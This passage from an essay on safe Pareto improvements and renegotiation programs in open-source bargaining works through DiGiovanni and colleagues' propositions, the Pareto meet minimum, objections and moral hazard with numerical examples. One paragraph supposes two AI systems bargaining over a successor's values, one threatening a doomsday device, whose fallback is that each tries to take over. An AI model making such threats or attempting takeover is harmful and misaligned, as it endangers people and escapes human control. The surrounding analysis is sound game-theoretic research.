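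DiGiovanni and colleagues say only that she must think this program sufficiently likely. To calculate a threshold, let *c* be the probability that he submitted it, and suppose that otherwise he submitted "always Slot 2". She then expects 3*c* from "always Slot 1". No other program can get her more than 1, because both of his possible programs would respond to it by picking Slot 2, which is worth 1 to her at best. So she should submit "always Slot 1" if *c* is above 1/3. For example, if *c* is 0.5, she expects 1.5.

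If player 2 has the mirror image of these beliefs, he submits "always Slot 2". The assistants then pick different slots and both players get nothing, an outcome to which each had assigned probability 0.5. The programs' ability to read each other's code contributed to the clash, because each player made an unconditional demand in the hope that the other's program would read it and give way.

### A program with a second try

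A *renegotiation function* takes any outcome of the base game and returns an outcome at least as good for both players. For at least one outcome, the returned outcome must be strictly better for at least one player. In the Scheduling Game, one such function turns every clash into a meeting in Slot 3 and leaves all meetings as they are.

A renegotiation program combines a renegotiation function with a default, which is an ordinary program. DiGiovanni and colleagues write it out as an algorithm of eight lines:

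| Line | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program, with any renegotiation function |
| 2 | If it is, works out the default outcome **a**, which is what the two defaults would do against each other |
| 3 | Applies both programs' renegotiation functions to **a** and compares the results |
| 4 | If the results are the same, plays its own part in the new outcome |
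| 5–6 | If they differ, plays its own part in **a** |
| 7–8 | If the other program is not a renegotiation program, runs the default against it |

Line 1 checks for a structure rather than an exact copy, so two renegotiation programs can recognize each other even if their defaults have nothing in common. Line 2 runs only the defaults, so renegotiation programs don't simulate each other in an endless loop.

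The program falls back on its default in both line 6 and line 8. In line 6 the default reads only the other program's default, while in line 8 it reads the program that the other player submitted. A default that is sensitive to small differences in code might therefore act differently in the two cases.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that if both players put their programs into this algorithm with the same renegotiation function, the change is an SPI. Whatever the original programs were, both new programs pass the check in line 1 and arrive at the same **a** in line 2, which is what the original programs would have done. Since they use the same function, their results in line 3 agree, and both players carry out the new outcome. By definition, neither likes it less than **a**. In the Scheduling Game, players who demanded different slots now meet in Slot 3 and get 1 each instead of nothing.

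The new outcome can still be quite bad. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half whatever happens. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each system try to take over without using any doomsday devices. Both systems prefer this conflict to the device being set off.

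### What a player has to assume about the other program

Proposition 1 applies only if both players renegotiate. If player 2 does not renegotiate, or proposes something else, player 1's program falls back on its default. But his program might still respond in a way that leaves her worse off than if she had submitted the plain default.

DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude this with the no-punishment assumption that came up in the patent dispute, which is their Assumption 4. Let *p*ᵢ be a renegotiation program with default *d*ᵢ, and let *p*ⱼ be any program to which player *i* gives some probability. If *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ do not end up renegotiating with each other, then

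1. *p*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ) = *p*ⱼ(*d*ᵢ), and
2. *d*ᵢ(*p*ⱼ) = *d*ᵢ(*d*ⱼ), if *p*ⱼ is itself a renegotiation program with default *d*ⱼ and player *i* would use *d*ᵢ in a subjective equilibrium.

The first part requires the other player's program to treat a renegotiation program like its default, and the second requires the same of player *i*'s own default. The argument for the assumption is that a renegotiation program behaves just like its default when it isn't renegotiating, so it would be odd to respond to the two differently.

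Proposition 2 starts with a subjective equilibrium in which renegotiation programs are available but at least one player does not use one. If each player whose program does not renegotiate switches to a renegotiation program with the original as its default, and all players' beliefs stay the same, then under Assumption 4 the result is also a subjective equilibrium.

To prove it, let *p* be player *i*'s original program, which is optimal given her beliefs, and let *p*′ be the renegotiation version of *p*. Let *q* be any program she thinks player *j* might submit.

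**If *q* does not renegotiate**, *p*′ reaches line 8 and plays *p*(*q*), as *p* would have done. By the first part of the assumption, *q*(*p*′) = *q*(*p*). Both players therefore act as before, so player *i*'s payoff is unchanged.

**If *q* renegotiates but its proposal is different**, both programs reach line 6. Let *d* be the default of *q*. Then *p*′ plays *p*(*d*) and *q* plays *d*(*p*). If player *i* had submitted plain *p*, *q* would have reached line 8 and also played *d*(*p*). Her own program would have played *p*(*q*), which equals *p*(*d*) by the second part of the assumption, so her payoff is again unchanged.

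**If *q* renegotiates and the proposals match**, the players get the renegotiated version of the outcome (*p*(*d*), *d*(*p*)). With plain *p*, she would have got (*p*(*d*), *d*(*p*)), for the reasons in the previous case. The second part of the assumption still applies because it is about her default, not her proposal. A renegotiation function never makes anyone worse off, so she does at least as well with *p*′.

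So *p*′ does at least as well as *p* against every program she thinks possible, and therefore on average too. Since no program does better on average than *p*, *p*′ is also a best choice. The same argument works for player *j*, and for games with more than two players.

### A preference that may be no preference

A player has reason to renegotiate only if the two proposals might match. If player 1 is sure that player 2 will not renegotiate, or that his proposal will never match hers, then *p* and *p*′ have the same expected utility, so she loses nothing by submitting *p*. If he thinks the same about her, nobody renegotiates. Proposition 2 does not rule out this equilibrium, just as the availability of CliqueBot does not rule out the equilibrium in which both players submit DefectBot.

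DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore break ties by assuming that a player who expects the same payoff from both programs will choose the one that renegotiates, because players plausibly prefer strategies with more opportunities to coordinate. I find this reasonable as a description of cautious players, but it doesn't follow from maximizing expected utility. A slight disadvantage to renegotiating is enough to reverse the choice. If writing and checking the longer program lowers player 1's payoff by *k*, and a successful renegotiation turns a payoff of 0 into 1, she should use that program only if she thinks the probability of a clash followed by matching proposals is above *k*.

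The other limit is that Proposition 2 does not tell the players which renegotiation function to use, because it holds for any of them. Player 1 could propose to settle clashes by meeting in Slot 1, and player 2 could propose Slot 2. Both proposals are legitimate, since either meeting is better for both players than none.

They may have good reasons for these proposals. Say player 1 is certain that player 2 renegotiates with the default "always Slot 2", and thinks he will propose Slot 1 with probability 0.4 and Slot 3 with probability 0.6. If her own default is "always Slot 1", proposing Slot 1 gives her 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and proposing Slot 3 gives her 0.6. Going along with Slot 2 from the start would give her 1. So she chooses the default "always Slot 1" and proposes Slot 1 again when the defaults clash. If player 2 has mirror-image beliefs, he does the same for Slot 2. Neither expects any punishment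 and both are willing to renegotiate, but their proposals differ, so they miss the meeting and get nothing.

This counterexample matters because DiGiovanni and colleagues claim in their introduction that "SPIs are always used in subjective equilibrium". The two propositions support a weaker claim. Given the tie-breaking rule, every player uses some renegotiation program, but the improvement in Proposition 1 also requires the players to use the same function, or at least functions that agree about the clash that occurs. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the players have to coordinate on a function, and they then let programs propose sets of acceptable outcomes.

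### A program that punishes renegotiation

Programs that violate Assumption 4 are easy to write, and the Scheduling Game already contains one. Player 2's yielding program picks Slot 1 if player 1's code is "always Slot 1". Read literally, this condition fails for a renegotiation program with "always Slot 1" as its default, because that program has other code around the default, so player 2's program picks Slot 2. Since player 2's program does not renegotiate, player 1's program runs its default and picks Slot 1. She gets nothing, whereas the plain default would have got her 3.

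So Proposition 2 does not apply to the beliefs that made the players clash. This may be only a matter of shorthand, since player 2 could easily write a longer program that also yields to the renegotiation version. But which of the two programs he has written matters a good deal. Suppose player 1 assigns probability 0.5 to a yielding program, 0.3 to a renegotiation program that, like hers, would settle clashes in Slot 3, and 0.2 to plain "always Slot 2".

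| Player 2's program | Probability | Her payoff from "always Slot 1" | From the renegotiation version, if the yielding program recognizes it | From the renegotiation version, if the yielding program wants the exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to "always Slot 1" | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Renegotiates, with "always Slot 2" as default | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Always Slot 2" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
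| Expected payoff | | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

If the yielding program recognizes the renegotiation version, renegotiating raises her expected payoff by 0.3. If it requires the exact text, renegotiating lowers her expected payoff by 1.2. Changing the default or the proposal would not make renegotiating worthwhile, because no renegotiation program can get more than 1 from any of these three opponents. "Always Slot 1" is then strictly better than every renegotiation program, and the conclusion of Proposition 2 is false.

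But she does not need to be certain that nobody will punish her. Let *m* be the probability that the defaults clash and the proposals match, and *s* the probability that player 2 would give way to the plain demand but not to its renegotiation version. Switching to the renegotiation version adds *m* to her expected payoff and subtracts 3*s*, so it is worth doing if *m* > 3*s*. If *m* is 0.3, for example, she gains by switching as long as *s*, the probability of punishment, is below 0.1.

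This also means that the tie-breaking rule can't be replaced just by assuming that a reasonable player gives every possible program at least a tiny probability. She would then always see some chance of a match, which would break her indifference, but she would also see some chance of punishment, and the assumption doesn't determine which is larger.

### Would a rational player write such a program?

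The argument against expecting punishment is that it usually hurts the player who inflicts it. When player 2's program meets a renegotiation program whose default is "always Slot 1", he gets 1 by giving way and nothing by holding out. Holding out cannot deter her either if the players choose their programs independently. He also loses any chance to renegotiate, because a program that is tougher on renegotiators than on their defaults lacks the structure that line 1 checks for, so it never reaches line 4. DiGiovanni similarly argues in the research agenda that if A offers a fallback only to those who do not bargain harder against users of SPIs, B would defeat his own purpose by bargaining harder.

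Still, player 1 may be unable to rule out punishment even if she knows that player 2 maximizes expected utility. Player 2's program only has to be a best reply to the programs he thinks he might meet. If he is sure that nobody renegotiates, the version that accepts only the exact text is as good for him as the longer one and simpler to write, so he might use it and punish her unintentionally.

He might also do it on purpose. DiGiovanni reports an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden that agents may base their demands on coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, for fear that using finer ones would let the other side exploit them. For example, player 1 could exploit the yielding program only because it read her code closely enough to recognize her demand.

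Coarse reading could lead to punishment. Suppose, for example, that player 2's program checks only whether the other program renegotiates. He believes that 40 percent of renegotiators have "always Slot 2" as their default and the rest have "always Slot 1". He believes that only 10 percent of other programs always pick Slot 2 and the rest always pick Slot 1. Suppose also, in renegotiation's favor, that all renegotiators settle their clashes in Slot 3.

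| Player 2's program | Expected payoff against renegotiators | Expected payoff against others |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate, with "always Slot 2" as default | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Renegotiate, with "always Slot 1" as default | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Slot 2 against renegotiators, Slot 1 against others | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The program in the last row punishes renegotiation. It is better for him than the second program in any population that includes renegotiators, and better than the first if fewer than half of the people he might meet renegotiate. So he has a reason to punish renegotiators when they are a minority and tend to make softer demands than other people. It is hard to say whether they would, because people who prepare for a failed negotiation may be more accommodating in general, or may feel safer asking for more.

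But player 2 does worse by reading so little. A program that also read the default could give way to "always Slot 1" and take Slot 2 from everybody else, which would get him 1.8 against renegotiators and 1.2 against others. He is free to write that program in a program game, and would have a reason not to only if he thought player 1's program might read his in turn and be tougher on programs that look closely. DiGiovanni treats the strength of this objection as an open question. I expect deliberate punishment to be rare among players who can read each other's code perfectly, and accidental punishment to be rare once renegotiation is common enough that people write their programs with it in mind. The first few players to renegotiate can be least sure of avoiding either kind of punishment, and they are also the least likely to meet somebody whose proposal matches theirs.

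## Agreeing on which improvement to make

Two parties who are willing to renegotiate may still fail to agree, because each may insist on a different improvement. North might agree to replace war with a lottery only if the odds match those of the war, which would leave it with 60 and South with 40. South might agree only to a lottery with even odds. Both countries prefer either lottery to war, which leaves them with 30 and 10, but if neither gives way, they go to war anyway. (A footnote in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes a similar standoff.) Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of choosing among SPIs the *SPI selection problem*. It means the parties still have to agree on what is fair, which SPIs were meant to avoid.

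Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whatever SPI the other side demands, provided that no further SPI could improve on the result. But if South accepted every lottery that it prefers to war, North could propose one that North wins with probability 0.89. South would then get 11, barely more than the 10 it gets from war and much less than the 50 it would get at even odds.

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for an option between insisting and complying, asking how much a party can agree to accept without giving the other side a reason to demand more.

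### The least that an efficient outcome can give

Their answer depends on the *Pareto meet minimum*, or PMM, which gives each party the least it receives in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In symbols, party *i*'s payoff at the PMM is

*m*ᵢ = the minimum of *u*ᵢ(**a**) over all Pareto-efficient outcomes **a**.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are a meeting in Slot 1, with payoffs (3, 1), a meeting in Slot 2, with payoffs (1, 3), and lotteries between the two. Slot 3 is not efficient, because Slot 1 is better for player 1 and equally good for player 2. Each player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1), which is also the payoff pair in Slot 3.

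The two minimums usually come from different outcomes, so the PMM is normally inefficient. Starting from the PMM, either player could move to their favourite outcome without making the other worse off. For example, player 1 could move from Slot 3 to Slot 1, and player 2 would still get 1.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* introduces the PMM with a game called the Costly War. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100, and a war costs each of them 50. Suppose that war therefore leaves each with −50. They choose their strategies without communicating. Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will probably give in only if she commits to fighting unless she gets the whole territory, so she makes that commitment. Bobbesia reasons the same way, and they go to war. Every complete division of the territory is efficient, including those that give one country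 nothing, so the PMM is (0, 0).

Now suppose each country can also propose an outcome to replace war, which takes effect only if both propose the same one. They bargain exactly as before, and the proposals matter only if they fail to agree. In that case, any replacement that gives each country more than −50 is better for both than war. As long as the replacement gives neither country more than 0, moving it towards (0, 0) helps both, so they have no reason to disagree. Above (0, 0), they return to the original dispute, because each country wants the replacement to be its own favourite division.

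### Accepting more than one outcome

The renegotiation programs described so far each specify a single outcome to replace each clash. They fail if the two countries' programs specify different outcomes, as they might in practice. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap, called the *agreement set*.

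Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game have clashed and are about to get nothing. Player 1 thinks player 2 will probably hold out for Slot 2 but might accept Slot 1. If she could propose only one outcome, she would have to choose between Slot 1, which he will probably refuse, and something worse for her. If she can instead name a set of outcomes she would accept, she can include Slot 1 and every outcome that is no better for either player than Slot 1. If he does the same for Slot 2, the sets overlap, and Slot 3 is the best outcome in the overlap for both players. If his set includes Slot 1, she gets a payoff of 3.

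Adding the PMM to her set can make a player worse off. Suppose player 1's program accepts only a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a meeting in Slot 1 and a 0.2 chance of no meeting. The lottery is worth 2.4 to her and 0.8 to player 2. The program is unusual, but DiGiovanni and colleagues want a guarantee that works for any program a player might start with. Player 1 considers adding Slot 3 to reduce her chance of ending up with nothing.

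| What player 2 accepts | Her payoff if she accepts only the lottery | If she always accepts Slot 3 too | If she accepts Slot 3 only when he refuses the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The lottery or Slot 3 | 2.4 | 1 or 2.4 | 2.4 |

When player 2 accepts both the lottery and Slot 3, player 1 prefers the lottery and player 2 prefers Slot 3. If the programs settle on Slot 3, player 1 has lost 1.4 by adding it. She would therefore add Slot 3 only if she thought player 2 was likely enough to refuse the lottery.

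In the last column, player 1 avoids this risk by making her set *conditional* on how player 2's program chooses its own set. She can then accept Slot 3 from a program that would otherwise leave her with nothing, without accepting it from one that would have given her 2.4.

### Choosing from the overlap

If the agreement set contains several outcomes, both programs use the same *selection function* to pick one. The function must pick an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the set. It must also be *transitive*, meaning that if the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the original pick, the new pick must be at least as good for both as the original.

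For example, suppose the agreement set contains the lottery worth 2.4 to player 1 and 0.8 to player 2, and its mirror image, worth 0.8 and 2.4. The function picks the lottery that favours player 1. The players then add an outcome worth 2.4 and 1, which is as good for her as the old pick and better for him. If the function then switched to the mirror image, its pick would still be efficient, but player 1 would lose 1.6. If she expected this, she would refuse to add anything.

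The players also need to agree on a selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this doesn't recreate the selection problem, because the players can reach any outcome under any function by shrinking their sets to that outcome alone. If a function favours player 1, player 2 can compensate by accepting fewer outcomes. The players should therefore expect the same results under every function. They still have to use the same one, just as they have to write their programs in the same language, but neither has a reason to dispute which one.

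This argument is plausible but depends on the players' beliefs. A player who expected the other side not to adjust fully to an unfavourable function would still prefer the function that favours him.

### Algorithm 2 and the Pareto meet projection

DiGiovanni and colleagues combine these pieces in their Algorithm 2, which they call *conditional set-valued renegotiation*.

| Line | What the program does |
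|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the other program also uses Algorithm 2, with any rule for choosing its set |
| 2 | If it does, works out what the two defaults would do against each other |
| 3 | Finds the agreement set, given that default outcome and both programs' rules |
| 4–5 | If the agreement set is not empty, replaces the default outcome with the one that the selection function picks |
| 6 | Plays its own part in the resulting outcome |
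| 7–8 | If the other program does not use Algorithm 2, runs the default against it |

The algorithm leaves open which outcomes a player should accept. For this, DiGiovanni and colleagues define player *i*'s *Pareto meet projection* of an outcome **a**. It is the set of all outcomes **b** for which

*u*ⱼ(**b**) = max(*m*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ(**a**)) and *u*ᵢ(**b**) ≥ max(*m*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ(**a**)).

If the other player's payoff was below his PMM payoff, player *i* raises it to that level, and otherwise she leaves it unchanged. She accepts any payoff for herself that is at least as high as both her PMM payoff and her original payoff.

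The table gives some projections in the Scheduling Game, assuming the players can use lotteries to reach payoffs in between.

| Outcome to be improved | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Payoffs where the projections meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meeting (0, 0) | He gets 1, she gets 1 to 3 | She gets 1, he gets 1 to 3 | 1, 1 |
| The 0.8 lottery (2.4, 0.8) | He gets 1, she gets 2.4 to 3 | She gets 2.4, he gets 1 to 1.6 | 2.4, 1 |
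| Slot 1 (3, 1) | Slot 1 itself | Slot 1 itself | 3, 1 |

If both players accept their own projections of the same outcome, the sets of outcomes they accept always overlap where the projections meet, so neither has to guess what the other will propose. At that point, each player gets the larger of their PMM payoff and their payoff from the original outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues define the *PMP-extension* (short for Pareto meet projection) of a program as the same program with a larger set. Against each other program, the extension also accepts its owner's projection of the outcome the two would otherwise have reached. This requires conditional sets, because that outcome depends on the other program.

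### What the players have to believe

A player has reason to switch to the extension only if the other side won't respond by treating her worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues state this as Assumption 8, which has two parts:

- (i) A program that does not use Algorithm 2 responds to a program that does exactly as it would respond to that program's default. This applies to every such program that a player would use in a subjective equilibrium or thinks the other might use.
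- (ii) If player *i* extends her program, the other player's program accepts everything it would have accepted before, and possibly some outcomes from her projection too. If it would have accepted the set *S*, it now accepts *S* ∪ *V*, where *V* is some part of her projection and may be empty.

Theorem 3 applies to a subjective equilibrium in which at least one player gets less than the PMM payoff, when the selection function is transitive, the players can choose from a continuous range of actions, and their beliefs satisfy Assumption 8. If every player switches to the extension of their program while all beliefs stay the same, the result is also a subjective equilibrium, and every player gets at least the PMM payoff.

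The proof compares player 1's original program with its extension against any program *q* she thinks player 2 might use. By part (i), a program without Algorithm 2 behaves like one that uses the algorithm but never accepts anything, so the proof can treat every program as using Algorithm 2. Let **a** be the outcome her original program would reach with *q*.

If *q* accepts nothing in her projection of a, then by part (ii) *q* accepts the same outcomes as before the extension, so the agreement set and her payoff stay the same.

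If *q* accepts something in her projection and the programs would otherwise have failed to agree, they now settle on an outcome in her projection. Every outcome in that projection is at least as good for her as **a**.

Suppose *q* accepts something in her projection and the programs would have agreed on *a* anyway. Then the agreement set gains only outcomes that both players like at least as much as *a*. Since the selection function is transitive, the new outcome is at least as good for both players as *a*.

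The extension therefore does at least as well as the original against every program she considers possible. The original was already one of her best choices, so the extension is too. The same is true for player 2. Once both have extended their programs, neither gets less than the PMM payoff, because their projections overlap.

As with ordinary renegotiation, the proof shows only that a player loses nothing by switching. DiGiovanni and colleagues again assume that an indifferent player will choose the program that accepts more.

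A player could also add only the part of her projection that she likes best. If player 1 added only Slot 1 and player 2 added only Slot 2, they would not reach an agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a player who does this can still extend the resulting program. Player 1 would then ask for Slot 1 and accept the rest of her projection only if player 2's program rejected Slot 1. This leaves her no worse off, provided that player 2's program does not reject Slot 1 precisely because she would accept something else.

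### Why offer nothing more generous?

Player 1 could go further and accept a coin flip between Slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player. But suppose player 2's program would otherwise have accepted Slot 1, which is worth 1 to him. If he knows she will accept the coin flip, he has a reason to remove Slot 1 from his set, because he would then get 2 instead of 1. She would get 2 instead of 3.

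He has no such temptation under her projection, because he gets exactly 1 in every outcome in it. Refusing some of those outcomes can change her payoff but not his. This is the argument for part (ii) of Assumption 8. DiGiovanni gives a rough version in the research agenda, where he says that a party creates no perverse incentives if it falls back only on outcomes that leave the other side no better off than if the other side had conceded everything.

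Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in this argument, and DiGiovanni agrees. The extended program offers a fallback to anyone who uses Algorithm 2, however hard they bargain, so player 2 has little to lose by bargaining harder. He can't get more than 1 from the fallback, but he may hope that player 1 will give in before the fallback is used.

Suppose player 2's program can accept Slot 1 or hold out for Slot 2. He thinks player 1's program will give in with probability *r* if his holds out.

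| Player 2's choice | His expected payoff if she offers no fallback | If she falls back on Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Slot 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold out for Slot 2 | 3*r* | 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* |

Without the fallback, he should hold out only if *r* is above 1/3, but with it he should hold out if there is any chance that she will give in. If *r* is 0.2, for example, holding out is worth 0.6 to him without the fallback and 1.4 with it.

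Player 2's program can read Player 1's, so he can have it accept Slot 1 if she offers no fallback and hold out if she does. Offering a fallback then lowers her payoff from 3 to 1, whether she gives in or falls back. Part (ii) rules out such a program, because it removes Slot 1 from its set in response to her extension.

Offering the fallback may still be worthwhile for player 1. Suppose her program never gives in. Let *h* be the probability that player 2 holds out whatever she offers, and *s* the probability that he holds out only because she offers the fallback. Offering it gains her 1 in the first case and loses her 2 in the second, so she should offer it if *h* is more than twice *s*. But Theorem 3 requires *s* to be zero, and Finnveden's objection gives player 2 a reason to make *s* positive.

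DiGiovanni proposes fixing this by making the offer conditional. In the example, player 1 would offer Slot 3 only to a program that would have accepted just as much from her if she had offered no fallback. A program that refuses Slot 1 because of her offer then doesn't receive the offer. Holding out in response to the fallback is again worth 0.6 to player 2, so he does better to accept Slot 1. A program that would have held out anyway still gets Slot 3, which is the case the fallback is meant for. If player 2 expects most people to offer fallbacks, he may decide to hold out against everyone, but then player 1 can't change his mind by withdrawing her own offer.

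DiGiovanni writes in the agenda that Algorithm 2 should be reworked, and that the repair looks straightforward but still has to be checked formally. The objection removes much of the reason to expect that rational players would have the beliefs Theorem 3 assumes when the fallback is unconditional, though the theorem still holds for any players who do have them. The repair also requires the programs to do more, since player 1's program must work out how player 2's would have responded to a program that player 1 did not submit.

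### Why the players may get no further

Suppose the guarantee works and the players end up in Slot 3 with 1 each. Both would prefer the coin flip, so why don't they keep renegotiating until they reach an efficient outcome?

The players' beliefs may give them no reason to agree on an improvement. Suppose player 1 is almost certain that player 2's program will accept Slot 1, and player 2 is almost certain that player 1's program will accept Slot 2. Then neither has a reason to accept anything that gives the other more than 1, and their sets have nothing better in common than Slot 3. Neither player expects to be punished, so these beliefs are compatible with Assumption 8.

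More rounds might not help. In an appendix, DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that repeat the procedure a fixed number of times, using the result of each round as the default for the next. Their Proposition 5 covers games that are not zero-sum, have a continuous range of possible payoffs, and have no outcome that gives more than one player their best payoff. In these games, for any number of rounds and any positive amount, however small, there is a subjective equilibrium in which every round improves on the last but no player finishes more than that amount above the PMM payoff.

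For example, suppose that both players start with a payoff of 1 and that there are ten rounds, each of which takes effect only if it leaves both players better off. Player 1 believes that player 2 will let her payoff rise by up to 0.19 per round. She has to give him something in each round, so she lets his payoff rise by 0.01. She expects to finish with 2.9 and leave him with 1.1, which is an efficient outcome. She sees no gain from conceding more. But player 2 has the same beliefs about her and also concedes only 0.01 per round. All ten rounds take effect, and both players finish with 1.1.

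So the PMM is the most that DiGiovanni and colleagues can guarantee from these assumptions. Players with more accurate or more cautious beliefs may do better. In the Scheduling Game, for example, a player who thought the other would reject anything worth less than 2 to him would accept the coin flip.

### Earlier results with the same bound

DiGiovanni and colleagues take the term "Pareto meet" from the economist Matthew Rabin, who arrived at the same bound in *A Model of Pre-game Communication* (1994). Rabin's players talk before choosing their actions simultaneously. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he showed that players in bargaining problems get at least their PMM payoffs in a *negotiated equilibrium*, where each player knows the other's strategy exactly, apart from any randomization. Under a weaker concept, *negotiated rationalizability*, they may get less. Vasco Santos (2000),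 in *Alternating-announcements cheap talk*, found similar results for players who take turns speaking.

Subjective equilibrium is closer to the weaker of Rabin's concepts, since it allows players to be wrong about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues obtain the bound in a setting where players can make the kinds of mistakes that cause bargaining to fail. But unlike Rabin's players, who can only talk, theirs can bind themselves to conditional offers, and they must be certain that nobody will punish them for accepting more outcomes.

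Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2013 for bargaining between agents who have different notions of fairness. According to Macé and colleagues, his procedure also guarantees the PMM if all the agents use it. He did not show that each agent would prefer to use it. Theorem 3 was meant to show this, but the case for it is incomplete until somebody confirms the repair to Algorithm 2. Macé and colleagues also mention a 2022 proposal by the writer Diffractor, which uses the PMM as the disagreement point for dividing the remaining gains but does not address how the agents would coordinate on that division.

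### What the guarantee is worth

Under the assumptions of Theorem 3, each player gets at least the larger of the default payoff and the PMM payoff. How much this helps depends on how bad it is for bargaining to fail. The table compares several disputes.

| Dispute | Payoffs if bargaining fails | PMM | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
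| Threat against the hotel owner | −10, −2 | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| A pie of size 1, lost if demands clash | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| North and South | 30, 10 | 0, 0 | 30, 10 |
| Demand Game | −3, −3 | −5, −5 | −3, −3 |

The guarantee rules out any outcome worse for a player than conceding everything. In the Costly War, this saves each country 50. The hotel owner would lose 4 by giving up the licence and 10 from the smear campaign, so the guarantee saves her 6. A fallback with these payoffs might be that she loses the licence but the rival doesn't get it. The gain is greatest when failure would be a catastrophe for everyone. If two nuclear powers satisfy the assumptions and would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation.

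In the simplest bargaining problem, dividing a pie, the PMM guarantee is worth 0. A player who concedes the whole pie gets 0, and so do both players if their demands clash. If both demand 0.6, for example, they each get 0, which is still their PMM payoff. The Scheduling Game differs because a player who gives way completely still attends the meeting, which is worth 1.

Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee North and South any benefit either, because each would rather fight than surrender the whole territory. Both would prefer a lottery at the war's odds to fighting, but that lottery gives each of them much more than complete surrender would. If North insists on odds of 0.6 and South on even odds, Theorem 3 doesn't rule out fighting.

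In the Demand Game, the PMM is worse than war. A country with no army gets −5 if the other invades it. This outcome is efficient because the invader gets 5, its highest possible payoff, so it counts towards the PMM even though neither country would disarm by default. If the two countries could rule out disarmament beforehand, only the four outcomes with armies would remain. The lowest payoff either country gets in the efficient ones is 0, so the guarantee would make each country 3 better off when they would otherwise have gone to war. The value of the guarantee can therefore depend on whether the description of the game includes options that nobody would take.

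To work out these numbers, the players have to know each other's payoffs. Player 1 needs to know player 2's payoff in the efficient outcome he likes least to find her projection, and he may have a reason to exaggerate it. DiGiovanni and colleagues think that programs that conditionally disclose private information could extend the result to players who don't know each other's payoffs, but they leave this for future work.

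## How the prospect of an SPI can raise demands

An SPI is safe whatever strategies the parties start from, but parties who know that a failed negotiation will do them little harm may start from different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer take the parties' default instructions as given, and the results about renegotiation assume fixed default programs, so neither covers a party that asks for more because the fallback exists. Insurers call this problem *moral hazard*, as when someone with an insured car has less reason to lock it.

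### A demand that rises as conflict gets cheaper

Suppose Alma and Bruno each run a building firm and have jointly won a contract worth 1. Each tells the client what share they want, without knowing what the other is asking for. If the shares add up to 1 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the client hires somebody else, and Alma and Bruno sue each other, which costs each of them *c*.

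Alma thinks Bruno is equally likely to ask for any share between 0 and 1. If she asks for *x*, their demands are compatible with probability 1 − *x*, so her expected utility is

*x*(1 − *x*) − *cx*,

which is highest when *x* = (1 − *c*)/2. If a lawsuit costs 0.5, she asks for 0.25.

Now suppose they can sign an agreement not to sue. The agreement is an SPI, since it changes nothing when their demands are compatible and saves each of them 0.5 when they aren't. But if Alma expects the agreement to be in force, *c* is 0 for her, and she asks for 0.5.

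| Bruno's demand | His payoff without the agreement (Alma asks for 0.25) | With the agreement, if Alma still asks for 0.25 | With the agreement, if Alma asks for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Bruno never does worse in the third column than in the second, as the definition of an SPI requires. He does much worse in the last column if he asks for 0.6, because he loses the whole contract. If Alma is right that his demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agreement lowers his average payoff by about 0.03 once she has adjusted to it. Her expected utility rises from 0.06 to 0.25.

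An SPI that removes only part of the cost of conflict can even increase the expected cost of conflict. If a lawsuit costs 0.9, Alma asks for only 0.05 and expects a clash with probability 0.05, so her expected legal costs are 0.045. If an SPI reduces the cost of a lawsuit to 0.5, she asks for 0.25 and her expected legal costs rise to 0.125. She is still better off, because she gets a larger share when they don't clash.

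Higher demands are not always harmful. If Bruno has the same beliefs as Alma, they each ask for 0.25 without the agreement, leaving half of the contract unclaimed. With the agreement they each ask for 0.5, and both are better off.

### When both sides end up worse off

Alma could be wrong about Bruno in this example, but less harmful conflict can leave both sides worse off even when their beliefs are correct. Suppose each of them now asks for either 0.4 or 0.6, and they split the contract evenly if both ask for 0.4. In one symmetric equilibrium, each randomizes between the two demands.

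| | Lawsuit after a clash | Agreement not to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each asks for 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of asking for 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 |
| Expected utility of asking for 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.49 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48 |
| Probability of a clash | 0.01 | 0.04 |

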